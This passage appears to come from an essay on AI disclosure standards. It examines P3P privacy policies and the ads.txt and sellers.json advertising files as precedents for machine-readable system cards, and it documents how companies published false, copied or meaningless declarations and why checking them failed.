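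The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) takes a more favorable view of gradual development. The essay compares disclosure systems to protocols, the shared rules that let independent parties communicate. In one of its examples, most governments and Europe's telephone monopolies backed OSI, an elaborate seven-layer networking standard, but the internet grew from simpler protocols that researchers improved as they used them. OSI is now used mainly to teach networking theory. The essay recommends that AI disclosures likewise begin with a minimal set and evolve. It compares AI companies' inconsistent reporting today with company accounts in the 1920s, before common accounting standards existed.

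Starting with a short list is sensible because it is quick to fill in and easy to correct. But some errors are much more likely than others to be corrected through use. If the owner of a web address enters the wrong server in the internet's directory, visitors cannot reach the site and the owner soon finds out. The entry is an authorising statement, because it determines where browsers go. If a developer publishes the wrong refusal rate, its product works exactly as before, so the developer may not notice the error.

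Accounting is therefore a closer precedent for system cards, because accounts are also descriptive and can be false. But common accounting principles did not emerge from use alone. According to the essay, the United States began moving towards them only after the crash of 1929, and outside auditors now check large companies' accounts. The essay also suggests that AI developers could show confidential information to trusted intermediaries instead of publishing it. Those intermediaries could do some of the checking that everyday use does not provide.

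### The disputed questions

Cranor observed in 2002 that P3P's supporters and critics generally agreed on the need for several kinds of privacy protection at once, and differed mainly over which deserved the effort. For structured system cards, the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

| Question | Supporters' case | Critics' case |
|---|---|---|
| Will developers publish them? | Yes, if the list is short and software fills in most of it | Only while regulators or large customers insist |
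| Will they be true? | More often than prose, because definite claims are harder to fudge | Not when an honest answer would lose business |
| Will anyone read them? | Software will, so people need not | Few people will set up the software or change its defaults |
| Can outsiders check them? | Yes, where they can repeat a test | Not where the evidence is inside the company |
| Will false claims be costly? | Yes, if customers leave or regulators act | Rarely, because few regulators have the staff to investigate |

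The last two questions need separate answers. Outsiders may easily check a benchmark score, but a developer that inflates it loses nothing if no customer or regulator responds. Conversely, a large fine for lying about stored prompts will deter few companies if nobody can inspect their servers.

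## P3P: declarations that browsers acted on but did not check

P3P was a large practical test of most of these questions. Thousands of websites published P3P declarations, and from 2001 Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then a very widely used browser, accepted or blocked cookies based on them. Researchers later collected the declarations, checked them against the format's rules and compared some of them with the sites' written privacy policies. Much of the evidence against P3P comes from Lorrie Cranor, who led its development and took part in the two largest audits.

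### The full policy and the compact policy

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, launched P3P as an official project in 1997. Its designers first wanted browsers to negotiate privacy terms with websites through rounds of offers and counter-offers. According to Cranor, they later cut this to a single round and then dropped it, partly so that sites could adopt P3P without installing special server software. That left a standard format for sites to declare their privacy practices. W3C (2002) made version 1.0 an official Recommendation in April 2002.

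A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. Most sites that use P3P keep an index file at the fixed address /w3c/p3p.xml, where a browser can look up which policy covers which part of the site. The policy identifies the company and then makes one or more "statements", each of which links a set of data to what the company does with it. The company fills in most of the policy by choosing from fixed lists, which Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, set out in full:

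| Field | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data category | 17 | Online contact details; health information; pages visited |
| Purpose | 12 | Providing the requested service; telemarketing |
| Recipient | 6 | The company's own agents; unrelated companies |
| Retention | 5 | Until the visit ends; indefinitely |
| Access | 6 | Users can see all their data; users can see none |

A company can also mark most purposes and recipients as opt-in or opt-out. Microsoft's guide for website operators, *Privacy in Internet Explorer*, gives the example of an invented company, Blue Yonder Airlines. Without the XML tags, the main part of its policy reads roughly like this:

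```
access:       contact details and some other data

statement 1
  data:       country, postcode, gender
  purpose:    analysis that does not identify the user
  recipient:  other companies
  retention:  set by business practice

statement 2
  data:       e-mail address
  purpose:    contacting the user (opt-in)
  recipient:  the airline and its agents
  retention:  only as long as the purpose requires
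```

P3P also has a shorter form for cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Browsers handle cookies constantly and need to decide about each one quickly. A site can therefore send a compact policy along with the cookie, a string of short codes that each stand for one of the options. The guide gives this one for Blue Yonder:

```
CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL
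```

CAO stands for the access users get, PSA for the analysis, and CONi for contacting users who have opted in. OTR and OUR are the two kinds of recipient, DEM is demographic data, and ONL is online contact details. Compact policies are optional, but W3C's rules require any site that sends one to publish a full policy too.

Shortening the policy to a string of codes removes its division into statements. The airline shares only demographic data with other companies, but the string makes it look as if it shares customers' e-mail addresses too. Microsoft's guide warns about this and recommends a separate policy for each kind of cookie. The guide's string also has no code for retention, although P3P requires at least one, perhaps because Microsoft wrote the guide before W3C had finished the specification.

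### Who adopted P3P, and why

EPIC and Junkbusters were largely right that few websites would adopt P3P. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reported that 10.25% of 5,739 sites had a P3P policy in 2003, and 13.59% of the 5,414 still reachable had one in 2006. About two-thirds of the net increase came from US government sites, where adoption rose from 2% to 32% after a 2002 law required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies. In a random sample of sites, adoption fell from 12% to 11%.

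Adoption was higher among popular sites. When W3C approved the standard, Cranor put adoption at 30% of the top 100 sites, according to KDnuggets' *W3C approves P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences)* (2002). Ten years later, Cranor gave a figure of about a third for the most popular sites. The figure depends heavily on which policies are counted. In August 2010, Leon and colleagues found compact policies on 48 of the 100 most-visited sites, but valid full policies on only seven.

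Compact policies spread because Internet Explorer required them. Version 6, released in August 2001, blocked many third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the one whose site the user is visiting. Advertising networks depended on these cookies to track people across sites. eWeek's *IE: Privacy Protocol Problem* (2001) reported complaints from web companies within two months. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* quoted internal AOL documents that described banner ads failing and users getting error pages because the ads' cookies came without a P3P policy. Cranor judged that some companies adopted P3P to present themselves as privacy leaders, but most did so to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies.

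W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies were still taking part, and it never finished version 1.1. Internet Explorer kept reading compact policies for years afterwards.

### How Internet Explorer decided

Microsoft (2001) announced that the browser would treat a cookie as "unsatisfactory" if its compact policy declared that the company used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without offering users a choice. Users could pick one of six privacy levels, but Leon and colleagues note that the vast majority kept the default, "Medium". At that level the browser handled a long-lasting cookie as follows:

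1. It checked whether the cookie came from the site the user was visiting or from a third party.
2. It looked for a compact policy. If there was none, it blocked a third-party cookie. It kept a cookie from the visited site, but would not send it back when that site later appeared as a third party on someone else's page.
3. If there was a policy, it searched for four codes covering physical contact details, online contact details, government identifiers and finances.
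4. It also searched for nine codes for purposes and recipients, such as telemarketing or sharing with unrelated companies. It skipped any that the site had marked as opt-in or opt-out.
5. If it found at least one code from each list, it blocked a third-party cookie and deleted a cookie from the visited site at the end of the session. Otherwise it accepted the cookie.

Suppose Blue Yonder places advertisements on other companies' websites, and sends its compact policy with the missing retention codes added:

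```
CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR BUS STP DEM ONL
```

This policy is valid and as accurate as the format allows. The browser finds ONL from the first list and OTR from the second, and ignores CONi because contact is opt-in. It therefore blocks the cookie, as though the airline were passing on e-mail addresses. If the airline follows Microsoft's advice and uses two cookies with separate policies, the browser accepts both, because OTR is in one policy and ONL and CONi are in the other.

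In 2010 Amazon's compact policy consisted of a single code:

```
AMZN
```

P3P has no such code. The browser detects a policy, finds nothing in it from either list and accepts the cookie. If Amazon had sent no policy, the browser would have blocked the same cookie in a third-party context.

When a disclosure is missing or malformed, a program can either *accept by default* or *reject by default*. Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies whose policy was missing and accepted those whose policy was malformed. This gave companies a strong reason to send a policy but no reason to make it meaningful.

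Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how the browser handled invalid policies. *Privacy Templates* (2010) describes the browser as treating them like missing ones, in which case it would have blocked Amazon's cookie. But Leon and colleagues found that the browser ignored undefined codes and did not check whether the required ones were present. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) supports their account, since it describes rejecting undefined codes as an option that users of versions 10 and 11 could turn on.

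### Errors in full policies

The full policies also had many errors, although companies gained much less from falsifying them because Internet Explorer's filter never read them. Cranor and colleagues ran 14,720 full policies through a validator based on W3C's own. They found that 73% broke the format's rules, but only 9% had errors serious enough to prevent software from evaluating them. The most common fault, in 62% of the policies, was using a version of the format from before the final standard, but software could usually still read that version.

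To check accuracy, the researchers looked at the 21 sites that used P3P among 75 very popular ones, and compared each site's P3P policy with its written policy. Students read the written policies and coded them in P3P's vocabulary, which took 20 to 40 minutes per policy. Software then compared the two versions and found between four and 17 conflicts at each of the 21 sites.

A conflict between a site's P3P policy and its written policy does not show which one is wrong. Some conflicts were minor. Hotmail's P3P policy offered users slightly less access to their data than its written policy did. Yahoo declared more data collection and sharing in P3P than in its written policy, possibly to cover the many customer websites it hosted. Users who see an exaggerated declaration like Yahoo's at least know the worst case.

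Other conflicts could have seriously misled people. Eleven sites disclosed sharing with third parties in their written policies but left it out of their P3P versions, though some shared data only if users opted in. Ticketmaster declared that it collected no identifiable information, but ticket buyers had to enter their names and billing details. The bank Wachovia let people open accounts online but declared that it collected neither contact details nor government identifiers such as Social Security numbers. Wachovia also stated in its written policy that it had no P3P policy, and its customer service staff repeated this when the researchers asked. As with Norwell's forgotten logging, nobody at the company seems to have been maintaining the P3P file.

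The P3P versions did include some information that the written policies left out. Twelve of the 21 written policies did not mention how long the company kept data, but all twelve P3P versions did, because the field was compulsory. Making the field compulsory did not guarantee good answers, though, because eleven sites chose options that P3P permitted only if the written policy gave a timetable for deleting data, and none of the written policies gave one.

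Cranor and colleagues concluded that P3P was still generally useful for telling good policies from bad, because most errors did not change a site's overall rating. Their own figures give reason for more caution. They checked the P3P and prose versions of each policy against three privacy-preference settings. On the medium setting, the two versions gave different results at eight of the 21 sites, and at seven of those only the prose version triggered a warning. On the high setting, they differed at nine.

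### Errors in compact policies

In August 2010 Leon and colleagues sent a crawler to 55,636 web addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them. Most of the addresses came from the records of a privacy search engine that Cranor's group ran, and the rest from lists of popular sites, advertising networks and sites holding a privacy seal. The researchers could not investigate what so many companies did with their data, so their software looked for three kinds of fault visible in the policy itself: undefined codes, missing codes, and contradictions, such as declaring both that the company keeps no data after a visit and that it keeps data indefinitely.

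The study found at least one fault in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The most common fault was missing codes, with 6,402 cases, and 3,839 policies had undefined codes. These figures are a minimum for inaccuracy, because the tests would miss a false policy that had no formal faults. The total also depends on a few large hosts. Tripod, which hosted websites for its customers, accounted for 2,575 of the faulty policies, so a single correction by Tripod could have fixed nearly a quarter of the total.

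Of the sites with compact policies, 79% had no full policy, although the rules required one. Among sites whose compact policies had no errors, 27% had a full policy, compared with 10% of sites whose compact policies had errors. This fits the idea that many of the policies with errors came from people who only wanted browsers to accept their cookies.

At its default setting, Internet Explorer would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies. It would have rejected only 381 of all 33,139 policies, about 1%. A site gained nothing by publishing an honest policy that would get its cookies blocked, so it had reason to publish either no policy or a different one. This is a simpler explanation for the low figure than companies changing their practices to satisfy the filter, though some may have done so.

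Certified sites had faulty policies just as often. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies, again 34%, had faults. Cranor reports that TRUSTe acknowledged it did not routinely review P3P policies and did not expect to start.

### Mistakes, copying and evasion

Some of the faults are plainly mistakes. Site administrators wrote OPT instead of OTP, or used CUS, a code from an early draft that was replaced in the final version. Leon and colleagues left another 5,295 policies out of the total because their only fault was a redundant letter after the code CUR, which did not change the meaning. Some sites declared both that they kept no identifiable data and that they collected e-mail addresses, perhaps because their administrators did not realise that an e-mail address is identifiable.

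Many others copied a policy from somewhere else. A page on Microsoft's support website recommended this one to developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake, when a page displayed another page from the same site inside a frame:

```
CAO PSA OUR
```

A Microsoft page had taught developers to get around the company's own filter with a policy that had no codes for retention or the categories of data collected. The policy was invalid without those codes, but 2,756 sites in the sample used it. Microsoft removed the page soon after the study appeared.

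A longer policy came from a 2002 article on the O'Reilly technology site, whose author promised that it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting":

```
NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM
```

This one is valid, and 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of them by hand. They found no written privacy policy for 15, and none of the other 15 sites' policies properly matched the codes. The 34% error rate leaves out all 4,360 sites because the copied policy follows the rules. If they are included, 47% of policies were either faulty or copied from this article.

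Not everyone who copied these policies meant to deceive users, though users got false statements either way. In Carson's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, the privacy expert Jules Polonetsky describes how it often happened. A webmaster noticed that cookies were not getting through, treated this as a technical fault and found some code that fixed it. The webmaster had in effect written a new privacy policy for the company, which Polonetsky thinks was a job for its lawyers.

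Some companies clearly got around the filter on purpose. In January 2002, before P3P was final, Benjamin Wright was advertising a $49.95 monograph on how to send an acceptable compact policy with an extra code disowning it. Internet Explorer would ignore the extra code. In *Compact versus full P3P policy?*, Cranor (2002) replied that the code basically meant "just kidding", and that under P3P's rules an unknown code does not change the meaning of the rest of the policy.

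Large companies did not bother with the acceptable part. Besides Amazon's AMZN, its film database IMDb sent the code IMDB. Facebook's policy in 2009 was the single word HONK. By 2010 it had become DSP LAW, two valid codes about settling disputes, with nothing about data. After the study came out, Facebook replaced these with a sentence in English:

> Facebook does not have a P3P policy. Learn why here

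A web address followed. This was more candid, but only to a person who inspected the code. The browser found none of its listed codes in the sentence and accepted the cookie, just as it had accepted HONK. Facebook explained that W3C had stopped work on P3P and that most modern browsers did not fully support it. Google used a similar policy. In February 2012, Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing its privacy protections, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft: Google circumventing IE cookie protections too*.

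Facebook's complaint had some basis, but the company also had another reason to avoid P3P. Cranor thinks an honest compact policy would probably have led browsers to block Facebook's third-party cookies, partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking and partly because the format would have overstated what Facebook did with data.

### Lawsuits, and the end of browser support

False P3P policies carried some legal risk in principle. At a W3C workshop in 2002, officials from the European Commission, the Ontario privacy commissioner's office and the New York attorney general's office said that in their opinion a P3P policy binds a company as much as a written one. The FTC also appeared to have the power to act on false P3P policies, as it had with written ones. But by June 2012, no regulator had taken public enforcement action over P3P.

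Private lawsuits came first. In March 2011 a class action accused Amazon of using its compact policy to get around browsers' privacy settings. The court dismissed the case that December, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the policy harmed them. They revised their complaint, and in June 2012 the judge allowed one claim to proceed. Other plaintiffs sued Facebook and Google over their policies in early 2012. Harm is hard to show in such cases, because a person whose browser accepts an unwanted cookie may never find out and rarely loses money.

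Amazon had meanwhile changed its compact policy to one that appeared valid. Instead of a full P3P policy, it posted a note saying that P3P, with its "binary limitations", could not adequately express Amazon's practices, and asked people to read its ordinary privacy notice. P3P was supposed to save people from having to read such notices.

Microsoft later removed P3P support from Windows 10, and its *MSIEPrivacySettings element* describes support on earlier versions of Windows as minimal. Firefox, Safari and Chrome had never built P3P in, so no other major browser could take over.

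### Why P3P failed

Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blames the browser makers and told Out-Law News (2009), "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure." Websites had supplied the information, but browsers did almost nothing to show it to users. Internet Explorer could translate a full policy into plain language, but only if the user found "Privacy Report" in a menu. When Cranor asked audiences at her talks, almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of P3P.

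This helps explain why companies neglected their full policies, which hardly anyone saw. Better displays might also have attracted users, since some shoppers in one of Cranor's experiments paid more to buy from sites with better privacy ratings. But companies posted false compact policies because a popular browser did act on them, so neglect by browsers cannot explain those.

Cranor puts more weight on incentives. In 1997 the technology analyst Esther Dyson warned that industry disclosure schemes often fail without strong pressure from government or the public, because companies are too busy to adopt them and customers do not use the information. Cranor thinks this happened with P3P, as government pressure had eased by the time the standard was ready in 2002. Websites had little reason to adopt P3P without good tools for users, and toolmakers had little reason to build those tools until more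 websites adopted it. The adoption figures support this explanation, since use of P3P rose sharply on federal websites, which were legally required to publish machine-readable policies, but barely changed on most lists of commercial ones.

Others blamed the vocabulary but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some found it too complicated. People proposed about three dozen types of recipient before the group designing it settled on six, and Cranor later found that users needed to see only three. P3P also has four purposes for profiling, plus a fifth for customising a site without building a profile. These five accounted for more than 70% of the conflicts over purposes in the comparison of 21 sites, so they probably confused many people who were trying to be accurate.

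Other critics found the vocabulary too crude to express what companies did. Cranor replies that few of them gave concrete examples. The complaint is much stronger against compact policies, which cannot describe the handling of each kind of data separately. The Blue Yonder example shows that even a careful company could have trouble describing its practices in a compact policy. A better vocabulary would have prevented many honest mistakes, but it would not have given Amazon a reason to replace AMZN with an accurate policy.

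The lack of incentives for accuracy is therefore the main explanation. Companies had little to gain from an accurate policy. Their one strong incentive was to get past Internet Explorer's filter, and a false policy did that just as well.

### Would rejecting by default have saved it?

Leon and colleagues thought companies would correct many errors if the browser checked for them. Polonetsky similarly told Carson that companies would take more care if a wrong policy got their cookies blocked. Whether this would have worked depends on which errors the browser checked for. The table compares three versions of the filter for third-party cookies. The first is Internet Explorer's default. The second also rejects undefined codes, as Microsoft's strict option does. The third also requires a code from each of the five groups that P3P makes compulsory for sites that keep identifiable data.

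| Compact policy | Default filter | Undefined codes rejected | Required codes checked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMZN | Accepts | Blocks | Blocks |
| DSP LAW (Facebook, 2010) | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks |
| CAO PSA OUR (Microsoft's support page) | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks |
| The valid policy from the O'Reilly article | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Blue Yonder's combined policy, with retention codes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

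Microsoft's strict option rejected policies with undefined codes, but checking for required codes would have been more useful. The strict option would have caught AMZN and HONK, but not the policy from Microsoft's own support page, which consists of three valid codes and omits the rest. Rejecting undefined codes also makes a format hard to extend, because old software would reject policies that use new codes. A check for required codes catches AMZN too, without this drawback.

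Even the full check would have accepted the policy from the O'Reilly article. That policy was valid, but no written policy supported it at any site the researchers checked. Companies whose invalid policies were rejected could have copied it within minutes. Leon and colleagues acknowledged that stricter checks might lead to errors that software could not detect. The full check would also have kept blocking Blue Yonder's honest policy. No test of validity can fix either problem, because the browser had no information about what a company did with its data.

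Stricter checks would also have caused problems for Microsoft. In Leon and colleagues' sample, a browser that rejected every faulty policy would have blocked third-party cookies from nearly 11,000 more sites. Some pages would have stopped working properly, and users could have switched to browsers that ignored P3P. The best time to start checking would have been 2001, when companies were writing their first policies and already had to change their sites to suit Internet Explorer 6. By 2010, thousands of sites relied on the browser not checking their policies.

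Rejecting malformed policies would have had one real advantage: companies would have had to make specific claims about privacy. AMZN makes no such claim, so nobody can show that it is false. A company that sent the O'Reilly policy declared, among other things, that it kept no information identified with the user, and an investigator with access to its records could have tested that. This would have deterred false claims only if a regulator had been willing to investigate, and the FTC brought no P3P cases in the ten years after the standard was finished.

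## ads.txt: declarations that buyers of advertising acted on

An ads.txt file lists the companies that may sell a website's advertising space. Software that buys advertising can compare this list with an offer and refuse to pay if the two do not match. Internet Explorer could not check a P3P policy this way because it had nothing to compare the policy with. The advertising industry introduced ads.txt in 2017 to stop one kind of fraud, and within two years most popular sites that sold space by auction had published a file. In 2019 the industry added a companion file, sellers.json, to show who owns the accounts that sell the space. Sellers.json has worked much less well than ads.txt, although many of the same companies use both.

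### Counterfeit advertising space

Websites sell much of their advertising space in automated auctions that last a fraction of a second. When someone opens a page, the publisher (the company that runs the site) offers the space through an ad exchange, which holds the auction. The exchange sends a bid request, and software acting for advertisers replies with prices. The request includes the website's name, because advertisers will pay far more to appear on CNN's site than on an unknown one. The winning bidder may be another exchange that sells the space again, so there can be several companies between an advertiser and the publisher.

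Before ads.txt, advertisers could not tell which companies a publisher had allowed to sell its ad space. A fraudster could offer space "on CNN", charge CNN's prices, and show the ad on a worthless page or to nobody, a practice called domain spoofing. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019), cite reports that an operation called Methbot impersonated more than 6,000 publishers and earned $5 million a day. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), describe 3ve, a network of 1.7 million infected PCs and 10,000 fake sites that investigators broke up in 2018. The network sent between 3 and 12 billion bid requests a day, impersonated real publishers through more than 60,000 seller accounts, and cost businesses $29 million.

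A publisher cannot stop fraudsters from putting its name in a bid request, but it can publish a list of the accounts it has approved. Any buyer can then spot an account that is not on the list.

### How a buyer checks a bid

The IAB Tech Lab, an industry body that writes advertising standards, published ads.txt in May 2017. "Ads" stands for "Authorized Digital Sellers". A publisher puts the file at the fixed address /ads.txt on its site and writes one line for each account that may sell its space. These lines come from CNN's file of May 2019:

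```
google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0
rubiconproject.com, 11078, DIRECT, 0bfd66d529a55807
pubmatic.com, 156565, RESELLER, 5d62403b186f2ace
```

The first part of a line names the exchange, and the second gives the number of an account there. The third is DIRECT if the publisher controls the account itself, or RESELLER if another company manages it under contract. An optional fourth part gives the exchange's number with an industry certification body.

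Suppose an advertiser's software receives this invented bid request:

```
site:      cnn.com
exchange:  rubiconproject.com
account:   11078
```

The software searches CNN's file for a line containing both "rubiconproject.com" and "11078". It finds one, so it can bid. If a fraudster offered the same space through account 99999, the software would find no matching line and would not bid. The fraudster could write 11078 in the request instead, but would gain little. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022) point out in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* that the exchange pays whoever owns the account, so the money would go to CNN.

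Mistakes in the first two parts of a line mostly hurt the publisher. Bashir and colleagues cite a line that authorises "rubicnproject.com", which does not exist. A buyer that applied the rules strictly would refuse genuine offers from Rubicon Project, and the publisher would lose the sales. A meaningless line in ads.txt authorises nobody, unlike a meaningless P3P code such as Amazon's, which got cookies past Internet Explorer's filter.

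The publisher grants permission by listing the exchange and account number together. The third part of the line, DIRECT, describes who controls the account and grants no further permission. It can be false without invalidating the permission.

The check confirms that an account may sell CNN's space, but not that the space on offer is CNN's. A reseller that worked for both CNN and an obscure site could label the obscure site's space as CNN's, and the request would pass.

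### Who published the files, and why

Bashir and colleagues collected ads.txt files from the 100,000 most popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019. The share of sites with a file rose from 12.7% to 19.7%. Many of the others had no use for one, because they carried no advertising or did not sell it through exchanges. Among sites that appeared to sell by auction, adoption rose from 46.6% in April 2018 to 62.3% a year later. Adoption was much higher among sites with valuable advertising space to protect. In the top thousand, 87% of the auction-selling sites had a file, compared with 3% in the bottom thousand.

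Google, which ran one of the largest ad exchanges, put much of the pressure on publishers to adopt ads.txt. In 2018 it announced that by December the buying software in its exchange would purchase only space it could authenticate through ads.txt, unless advertisers switched the check off. This gave publishers a reason to post a file, because those without one would lose bids by default. If buyers refuse only the sellers missing from a publisher's list, a publisher can avoid the check by having no list.

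The December rule cannot explain why 46.6% of auction-selling sites already had an ads.txt file eight months earlier. Other exchanges had already begun to act, and OpenX announced a ban on unauthorised resellers in January 2018. Publishers also had their own reasons to stop impostors from selling ad space in their name. Adoption rose over the following year, which is consistent with Google's announcement prompting more publishers to act, but Bashir and colleagues had no comparison group to show how much of the rise Google caused.

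Google was also less strict as a seller than its rule for buyers suggests, and it sold a good deal of space that buyers could not verify. In the same data, only 59% of the publishers whose space passed through its exchange had an ads.txt file, compared with 91% at OpenX and 92% at AppNexus. Google's exchange served more than three times as many of these sites as any rival, probably including many small ones that had never heard of the standard. Some of the figures may also predate the December rule.

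Later crawls covered far more of the web and so found files on a much smaller share of sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found them on 456,971 of almost 7 million sites in early 2023. *Optimizing Multi-Tier Intermediation in Programmatic Advertising* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) found usable files on 143,965 of 2.2 million. Both shares are about 6.5%. They do not show that adoption has fallen, because neither study determined how many of the remaining sites sold advertising by auction.

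### Did sales follow the files?

Bashir and colleagues tested whether the industry obeyed the files by sending an automated browser to each site's home page and up to 15 other pages. The browser recorded the chain that led to each advertisement, in which one company's code loaded the next company's. The researchers used 135 million of these chains to work out who had sold to whom, and checked whether each seller was on the publisher's list.

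In April 2019, more than 70% of publishers with ads.txt files had no unauthorised sales in the data. On the measure the researchers followed over time, the share rose from 46% to 77% in a year. Unauthorised sales tended to happen after the ad space had already been sold at least once. In the most common cases, the buyers were mostly other exchanges, including eight of the sellers that publishers listed most often. Several of these companies had publicly called for strict enforcement.

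These figures are encouraging, but the test was lenient. It compared company names and ignored account numbers, so a sale through a fraudster's account at an approved exchange would have counted as authorised. A browser also records only completed sales. It cannot show how many false offers buyers turned down, or how many of the authorised sales would have gone through the same companies without ads.txt.

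The files contained many mistakes. Over the 15 months they named 2,381 different sellers, and 1,346 of those names matched no registered web address. These counts overstate how common errors were, because every new misspelling counts as another seller, while "google.com" counts once even though 17,771 publishers listed it. One publisher in ten had at least one badly formatted line. The median publisher listed 17 sellers, so it could easily miss the sales lost to one wrong line and leave the mistake uncorrected.

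Bashir and colleagues did not measure fraud. They tried to join the market as a publisher to run controlled tests, but every exchange they contacted wanted a site with millions of visitors. They mention a claim by Pixalate that ads.txt had reduced ad fraud by 10%. Pixalate sells fraud detection, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, and a fall in fraud after 2017 could have had other causes. The standard clearly makes one kind of fraud harder when the publisher has a file and the buyer checks it, but nobody has shown reliably how much money it has saved.

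### sellers.json and the two-sided check

CNN's file tells a buyer that account 11078 may sell its space, but says nothing about who owns the account. The sellers.json standard asks each exchange to publish a list of its accounts, with each owner's name and web address and whether the owner is a publisher, an intermediary or both. Papadogiannakis and colleagues print the matching entries for the question-and-answer site Quora:

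```
Quora's ads.txt
  google.com, pub-9435010515680227, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0

Google's sellers.json
  seller_id:    pub-9435010515680227
  seller_type:  PUBLISHER
  name:         Quora Inc
  domain:       quora.com
```

A buyer can now check a company's disclosure against a separate record kept by its business partner. Quora marks the account as its own, and Google's record names Quora as the owner. If Quora had made a mistake, a buyer would probably find it by comparing the two. Some entries in a system card could be checked the same way, such as a benchmark score that an outside firm measured and could publish itself.

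The check only works if both parties keep honest and current records. Vekaria and colleagues tested this on websites known for misinformation, which many advertisers want to avoid. They started with 669 such sites and found 251 that had an ads.txt file and ranked among the million most popular sites. They matched each with another site of similar popularity that also had a file, and compared both groups' files with the exchanges' lists:

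| Fault in the site's ads.txt file | Misinformation sites | Matched sites |
|---|---|---|
| Account marked DIRECT, but the exchange lists an intermediary | 64% | 51% |
| Account marked RESELLER, but the exchange lists a publisher | 65% | 47% |
| Account number missing from the exchange's list | 83% | 65% |
| Several accounts claimed, but the exchange lists only one | 49% | 33% |

The misinformation sites did worse on every measure, but the figures for the matched sites matter more to a buyer. Because about half of ordinary sites have a mismatch, a buyer who refused every mismatch would give up a large part of the market. A mismatch also doesn't show which record is wrong. Vekaria and colleagues call the missing account numbers "fabricated", but the same mismatch would appear if a publisher never deleted the line for a closed account.

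The exchanges' lists had serious faults too. The standard lets account owners ask for confidentiality, in which case the exchange publishes only the account number and type. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that Google had issued 1,277,156 account numbers by March 2023 and kept the owners of 75.5% of them confidential. Google says this is because many people register under their personal names. That is a fair reason to withhold a name, but Google also withholds the web address, so the buyer has nothing to compare with the site in the bid request.

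Some of the published entries were plainly false. Several exchanges had let people register accounts for youtube.com or facebook.com under their own names. Twenty-eight websites had copied Google's whole sellers.json file, including its contact details, and published it as their own.

When ad space passes through several companies, the buyer needs to check each one. The industry's standard for this is the supply chain object, which travels with the bid request and lists every company that has handled the space. Vekaria and colleagues found one in only 20.5% of the bid requests they captured on misinformation sites. Of those 3,796 objects, 719 matched the other records.

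### Unrelated sites, one account

Even when both records exist and agree about the account, they may not settle whose site an advertisement will appear on. Vekaria and colleagues explain the problem with an invented publisher, sportsnews.example:

1. The publisher applies to an exchange, passes its review and receives an account number.
2. It also owns nbanews.example, which puts the same account number in its own ads.txt file. The rules allow this, and it saves the company from running two accounts.
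3. The publisher then lets fakesportsnews.example, a low-quality site that the exchange would have turned down, use the number in return for a share of the revenue.
4. A buyer receives a request from the fake site, finds the account in the site's ads.txt file and in the exchange's sellers.json, and bids.

The exchange's record names sportsnews.example as the owner, and the buyer could notice that the request comes from a different site. But every request from nbanews.example has the same mismatch. To tell the honest case from the dishonest one, the buyer would have to know which company owns each site, and neither file contains that information. The industry calls an account shared by unrelated sites a "dark pool".

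Sites can also share an account without a private deal. Small publishers often hire a company to manage their advertising, and that company may sell all its clients' space through one account. Google has an official programme for such managers, and Vekaria and colleagues traced 27 misinformation sites to accounts within it. Google's policies barred advertising on sites that make unreliable claims, but it was unclear from its public documents whether Google or the managers had to check the sites.

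Two studies have counted shared accounts on a large scale:

| | Vekaria and colleagues | Papadogiannakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crawl | February 2022 | February–March 2023 |
| ads.txt files | About 20,000, from the top 100,000 sites | 456,971, from almost 7 million sites |
| Lines counted | All | DIRECT only |
| Shared accounts | 79,000 | 185,535 |
| Average number of sites per shared account | 70 | 122 |
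| Shared accounts known to have unrelated sites | About 37,000 | Almost 15,000 |
| Shared accounts with a misinformation site | 8,700 | Over 5,000 |

The second study counted fewer unrelated sites partly because it left out RESELLER accounts, which many unrelated publishers may legitimately share. It also identified the owners of only 3,981 websites, because most registration records hide them, so the true number is probably much higher. A few enormous groups raise the average to 122 sites, but half of the shared accounts had four sites or fewer.

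At the other extreme, 42,412 websites claimed direct control of the same account at the exchange Conversant. The account belonged to an advertising company, 33Across, which Conversant's list describes as an intermediary. Well-known sites such as WikiHow and IGN had the false line in their files. Papadogiannakis and colleagues doubt that tens of thousands of webmasters made the same mistake independently. They think resellers give their clients lines already marked DIRECT, because advertisers prefer to buy straight from publishers.

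Both studies found that shared accounts with a misinformation site had far more sites on average than other shared accounts (412 versus 20 in the 2022 data). This fits the suspicion that such sites hide in large groups, but some of the difference is bound to arise by chance, because an account with 400 sites is much more likely to include any given kind of site than an account with four. Papadogiannakis and colleagues also conclude that earlier work underestimated the problem by a factor of 15. That figure compares the average size of groups containing misinformation sites in their full crawl with the average among the 100,000 most popular sites. Adding millions of smaller sites can only make an existing group larger, so the comparison mainly shows that smaller sites share accounts too.

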